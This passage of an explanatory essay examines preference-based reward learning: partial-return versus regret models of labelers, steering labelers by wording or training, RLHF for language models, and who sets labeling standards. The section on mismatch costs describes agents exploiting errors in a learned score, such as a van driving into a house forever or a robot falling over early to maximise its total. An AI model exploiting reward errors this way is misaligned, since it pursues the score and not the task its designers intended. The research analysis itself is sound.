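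The experiments also make this argument harder to use, because the theory favors regret but people's judgments shifted much more clearly toward partial return. On the tunnel grid, where chance events give regret its biggest theoretical advantage, asking about decision-making had no measurable effect.

### What a mismatch costs

Steering labelers is worthwhile only if a mismatch between how people judge and how the algorithm assumes they judge does real harm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The algorithm then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function, which is the negative of each action's regret, and uses it as if it were a reward function.

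As Hatgis-Kessell's thesis explained, an exact copy of this function would be harmless. It can even make learning easier, because the score for each move shows immediately whether the move was right, whereas an agent usually has to discover that a move leads to reward many steps later. In simulations on 100 maps, agents learned faster from the approximate function than from the true rewards.

The harm comes from errors in the approximation. For example, the constant-shift problem could make all the scores in the delivery game 1.5 too high. Driving the van into a house should score −1 because it wastes a move, but the learned score would be +0.5. An agent that maximizes its total score can then drive into the house forever.

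Errors in the other direction matter when a task has no natural end. Suppose a robot should stay balanced indefinitely. Each correct move should score 0, and falling over should score −20 and end the task. If all the scores are 0.5 too low, staying balanced for more than 41 moves gives a lower total score than falling over at once.

Knox and colleagues trace these failures to loops, which are stretches of behavior that end in the state where they began. If any loop has a positive total score, the agent has a reason to repeat it forever and never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has a reason to finish, even by failing. The error does no harm when the task happens to require the behavior that the loops encourage. Across 1,080 learning runs, this explanation strongly predicted when the mistaken use of the function changed performance. But the researchers couldn't say what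 makes the loops in a learned function positive or negative, so a designer can't rely on the explanation in advance.

Adding segments with early endings, as in the delivery-grid study, greatly improved the results but didn't remove the problem completely.

A more direct remedy is to change how the agent uses the function. The agent can pick the action with the highest score in its current state instead of planning for the highest total. In the delivery example, driving toward the destination scores 1.5 and driving into the house scores 0.5, so the van makes the right move despite the error. This removes the mismatch without changing the labelers and avoids the computation needed for planning.

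This remedy works only if people judge by regret. If they judged by partial return, the scores would be ordinary rewards, and a van that always picked the highest immediate reward would go after coins and never plan a route. The scores also apply only to the map they came from, since a left turn that helps on one map can hurt on another. A learned reward function, however, can be used to plan on a new map, as Knox and colleagues did in the delivery-grid study.

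The 2024 results suggest that a mismatch is often tolerable, which weakens the case for steering. But they come from small grid worlds and computer-generated choices that followed regret exactly. Knox and colleagues say their findings don't make it safe to assume partial return, because the learned function can still lead an agent to seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason.

### The case of language models

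The 2024 paper also reinterprets how companies fine-tuned language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. Labelers compare responses to the same conversation, so each segment has only one step. The algorithm learns a score for each response.

If the score is a reward, finding the response that leads to the best conversation requires adding up the rewards from later turns too. The standard method ignores later turns and favors the response with the highest score now, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. Knox and colleagues call this choice arbitrary. The labels provide no basis for it, because a one-step segment has the same partial return whatever the discount factor is.

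If people judge by regret, the score already includes a response's effect on the rest of the conversation, so picking the highest-scoring response is correct for any discount factor. The algorithm is the same under both interpretations, but only the regret model explains why it should work in a conversation with several turns.

In the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) hypothesized that fine-tuning succeeds because labelers judge responses by regret and engineers unknowingly use an algorithm that suits such judgments. Neither the talk nor the later paper tests this on people who label language-model responses. The success of fine-tuning is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since the algorithm would be the same if labelers judged only the immediate value of a response.

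The rule that labelers follow could still affect how the model behaves. Suppose a user describes a problem vaguely, and one response guesses at an answer while another asks a question that would lead to a much better answer in the next turn. A labeler who considers only immediate usefulness may prefer the guess, while one who considers the whole conversation may prefer the question. The algorithm will raise the score of whichever response the labeler picks. A team that wants its model to ask useful questions therefore has a reason to tell labelers to consider the whole conversation, even though the two preference models lead to the same learning method.

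The partial-return and regret models differ when labelers compare stretches of conversation with several responses. With a discount factor of zero, the partial-return model would count only the first response, which makes no sense as a description of how people compare conversations. The regret model would add up the quality of all the responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect steering to be more useful for language models in longer tasks like these.

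### When people have no settled view

The distinction between values and their expression assumes that a labeler has a reward function before anyone asks a question. This was true in the delivery game because the researchers taught participants the rewards. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that it is true for many of the value judgments that companies collect to train language models. They note, for example, that people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

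Some labelers may never have thought about how closely a delivery robot may pass a child. Asking them about immediate outcomes draws their attention to the fact that nobody got hurt, while asking about decision-making draws it to the risk. If they had no view beforehand, they had no fixed reward function for the question to leave unchanged, and the question helped create their view.

Ghafouri and colleagues list signs that a preference is genuine: it stays the same over time and when the same question is put in different words, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related attitudes. Steering by wording can be compatible with this list even though it relies on people's answers changing with the question, because "better immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" mean different things and a person can hold a stable opinion about each. Researchers could check whether these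 opinions are stable by asking each question again some weeks later, and by rewording it without changing its meaning.

Consistency is less informative after training, because people who have learned a rule can apply it to the same pair in the same way every time, whatever they think of the result. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This person's answers will be consistent, but they will measure something other than what the researchers intended.

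A team's decision to keep or remove inconsistent labelers can also change a dataset's results substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent labelers from existing ratings of language-model content, the majority's judgment about harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The filtered ratings weren't necessarily closer to people's values.

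The same paper also offers some support for steering. It says that comparisons work best when labelers share an understanding of what they are judging. When people are asked "Which path do you prefer?", each has to choose a standard, and an algorithm may then treat different interpretations as different values. Explaining the question clearly would fix this fault in the survey. This supports explaining what a question means more than it supports correcting people until their answers match a formula.

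### A labeler who ignores the coming crash

Steering labelers toward partial return means asking them to ignore things they can see. In the car-and-wall example, a labeler who has learned the rule should prefer the car that is about to crash. The labeler knows this car is in trouble but gives the algorithm a label that implies the opposite.

The algorithm may still be able to recover this information. If other clips show cars hitting walls, it can learn how bad a crash is, then work out by planning that driving toward a wall is a mistake. Having labelers judge events while the algorithm predicts what they will lead to seems sensible for a computer game with a good simulator.

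Steering labelers is a worse idea when the data contain few crashes or the algorithm predicts badly. A team with physical cars will try to avoid crashes, so its labelers may see many near misses and no collisions. The labelers may also notice ice on the road that the team's simulator leaves out. In these cases, a labeler's concern about what happens next may be the algorithm's only information about the danger.

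People may also refuse to ignore the crash when they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two studies by Treiman and colleagues, from 2024 and 2025, on people who override their own judgment to teach an AI system. A labeler who thinks a car will learn from the answer has a reason to mark down dangerous driving, even after being taught to count only what happened in the clip.

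An unsteered answer may not be a neutral report of what someone values, because the labeler may already be giving the answer they think will have the best effect on the agent. Answering this way could also make the label more useful, since a team usually wants to know how an agent should behave, which may differ from what the labeler would do in its place. A team would at least need to tell labelers how the algorithm will use their answers. A labeler who knows that the algorithm plans ahead and learns about crashes from other clips has less reason to resist the rule.

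Regret also leaves out information. In the gamble, winning and losing have equal regret because both follow from the same decision, so a labeler who judges by regret never reports that winning is better.

### A closer fit is not the goal

A team could get perfect conformance by telling labelers to always choose the clip on the left and giving the algorithm a preference model that always predicts "left", but the algorithm would learn nothing about what anyone wants. Better conformance is useful only if people's choices still depend on their values in a way the algorithm can decode.

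Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues test the learned policies as well as the fit, and the two measures didn't always agree. In the delivery game, partial-return training greatly improved the fit but not the policies. Regret training in the space game seemed to produce better policies with no improvement in fit.

In a real project, a team can't make either check directly because it doesn't have the true reward function, which it would need to calculate partial return or regret and to score the final policy. The team would have to trust that an intervention that worked in a game would also work on its own task, where people's values are less clear and nobody has taught them what each outcome is worth.

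Labelers' own opinion of the rule is one of the few available warnings of a problem with it, and people trained to judge by partial return were lukewarm about theirs. A team could let labelers mark each pair on which they followed the rule but disagreed with the result. Many such marks on similar clips would suggest that the rule was keeping something people cared about out of the labels. This option would be easy to add and would work even without a known reward function.

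### Who chooses the standard

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that preference collection for language models is already far from neutral, because companies choose the labelers, tell them in advance what counts as good behavior, and filter out or merge their disagreements. This argument bears on the objection that steering interferes with answers that would otherwise be free of interference. Booth also worked on the delivery-grid study and the steering experiments.

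D'Alonzo and colleagues describe the process as part survey, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and part content moderation, because it determines what a system may produce. Judged as surveys, current methods fall short of established standards, particularly on construct validity (whether a question measures what researchers intend it to measure) and on defining the population that the labelers represent.

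On this view, it makes little sense to object to steering just because it influences people, since Christiano and colleagues also told their contractors how to judge clips. A team that tests its instructions and publishes the results is probably doing better than one that writes instructions without checking their effects. But the comparison with content moderation counts against steering, because teaching people to ignore what happens after a clip can make near misses acceptable, which is a decision about safety as well as measurement. According to the paper's review of OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onward, current disclosure is too limited for outsiders to assess such decisions.

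Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, offer a way to identify the decisions that steering takes away from labelers. They define discretion as the freedom labelers have in applying written principles to particular responses. If every principle favors the same response, the labeler has no discretion, and choosing a different one is arbitrary. If the principles conflict, the labeler must decide which should win. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) notes that, in Buyl and colleagues' analysis, the principle that wins in practice can differ between datasets or labelers.

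The distinction also applies to clips if we treat good results and good decisions as two principles. When one car both earns more and drives better, there is no conflict for steering to resolve. When one car earns more and the other drives better, an untrained labeler chooses which matters more, while a trained labeler applies the designer's choice. Steering therefore makes the answers more uniform by letting the designer decide the cases in which people would have used their own judgment.

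Whether steering labelers is acceptable depends on why the team is asking them. A delivery company that hires people to apply its own driving standard can reasonably train them to apply it the same way. Such training is much harder to justify if the team claims its data represent what the public wants. If the training removes a disagreement about risk, the team can no longer present the resulting agreement as a finding about the public.

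Whether steering is legitimate also depends on how open it is. The lessons told people which rule to follow, so they could notice when they disagreed with it. A reworded question has a weaker effect, but people who see only one version can't know that another might have changed their answer. Publishing the wording and results for both versions would partly fix this.

### Building a better preference model

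An alternative to steering labelers is to model their choices more accurately. The regret model, the model with three fitted weights, *Preference Transformer* and bootstrapped return are all attempts at this. They avoid most of the objections above because labelers can answer in whatever way seems natural.

Knox and colleagues' gamble shows the limit of this approach. If people judge purely by outcomes and make no mistakes, a perfect model of them will predict that they rank the win first, the safe option second and the loss third. But they would give the same answers whether a win was worth 11 or 9, so even a perfect model can't be used to work out which it is. When people's answers leave out information the algorithm needs, the team has to ask a different question, collect another kind of data or show different clips.

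In this example, choosing different clips might be enough. If labelers could compare a win plus a loss with the safe option, their ordinary judgments about outcomes would reveal more. The total is +1 when the win is 11 and −1 when it is 9, and its sign shows whether the agent should gamble. The team wouldn't need to teach labelers about regret, but it would need a task in which such clips are possible.

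A better model may also be harder to use. The regret model, for example, requires optimal state values. Contrastive preference learning, which Dandekar and colleagues used in their grid simulation, avoids calculating these values. Methods like this weaken one argument for steering people toward partial return, that the alternatives take too much computation.

### Allowing for error

A team can also accept that its preference model is wrong and try to limit the damage. For example, Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% of answers being random, which keeps an algorithm from treating one careless click as strong evidence. This doesn't help when people consistently follow a different rule from the one the model assumes, because their answers aren't random.

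The 2024 work on optimal advantage suggests more targeted safeguards. A team can include clips with early endings and check whether its agent has started to avoid finishing or to finish too soon. It can also compare the agent that plans for the highest total score with one that just picks the highest-scoring action. If the two behave very differently, the team has reason to look for a mismatch before trusting either. These checks require no change from labelers, so a team could try them before steering.

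Ghafouri and colleagues propose a more selective tolerance. They would give little or no weight to answers that change at random, and treat partly consistent answers with caution. This might remove noise that no preference model can explain. But it could also remove people who find a question difficult for good reasons, and the paper's own analysis shows that removing labelers can reverse the majority's judgment on many items.

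### Asking more than one question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting one dataset with questions about results and another with questions about decisions. An algorithm would then look for a single reward function that explains all the answers, using partial return for the first dataset and regret for the second.

In the gamble, answers about results show that winning is better than playing safe and losing is worse. If answers about decisions show that people would gamble, then winning must improve on playing safe by more than losing falls short of it. Drawing this conclusion takes both sets of answers. People who judge only by regret treat the win and the loss as equal, so their answers don't show which result is better.

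The extra information matters if conditions change. Suppose the chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. The combined answers imply that the agent should still gamble, but the answers about decisions alone don't, because they leave open which result is good and therefore whether the new odds are better or worse.

Asking labelers two questions would also address much of the objection about the coming crash. A labeler could report that the car heading for the wall has done better so far and that its driver is making a terrible decision. They wouldn't have to hide what they know, as long as the algorithm keeps the two kinds of answer separate.

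This approach still needs better questions than the ones Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried. In tasks without chance events, a team might use a neutral question for the second dataset, because untrained people already tended to follow regret. In tasks with chance events, outcome bias could make answers about decisions too similar to answers about results. Asking everyone both questions would double the work, and a person's first answer might influence the second.

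Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the idea to future work. In an experiment using the tunnel grid, one group could answer a question about results, another a question about decisions, and a third a neutral question the same number of times in total. If one reward function fitted to the first two groups' answers also predicted new choices of both kinds, the result would support the assumption that people were expressing the same values in two ways. If each question required a different reward function, either the questions had not led people to use the intended rules or people's values had changed with the question.
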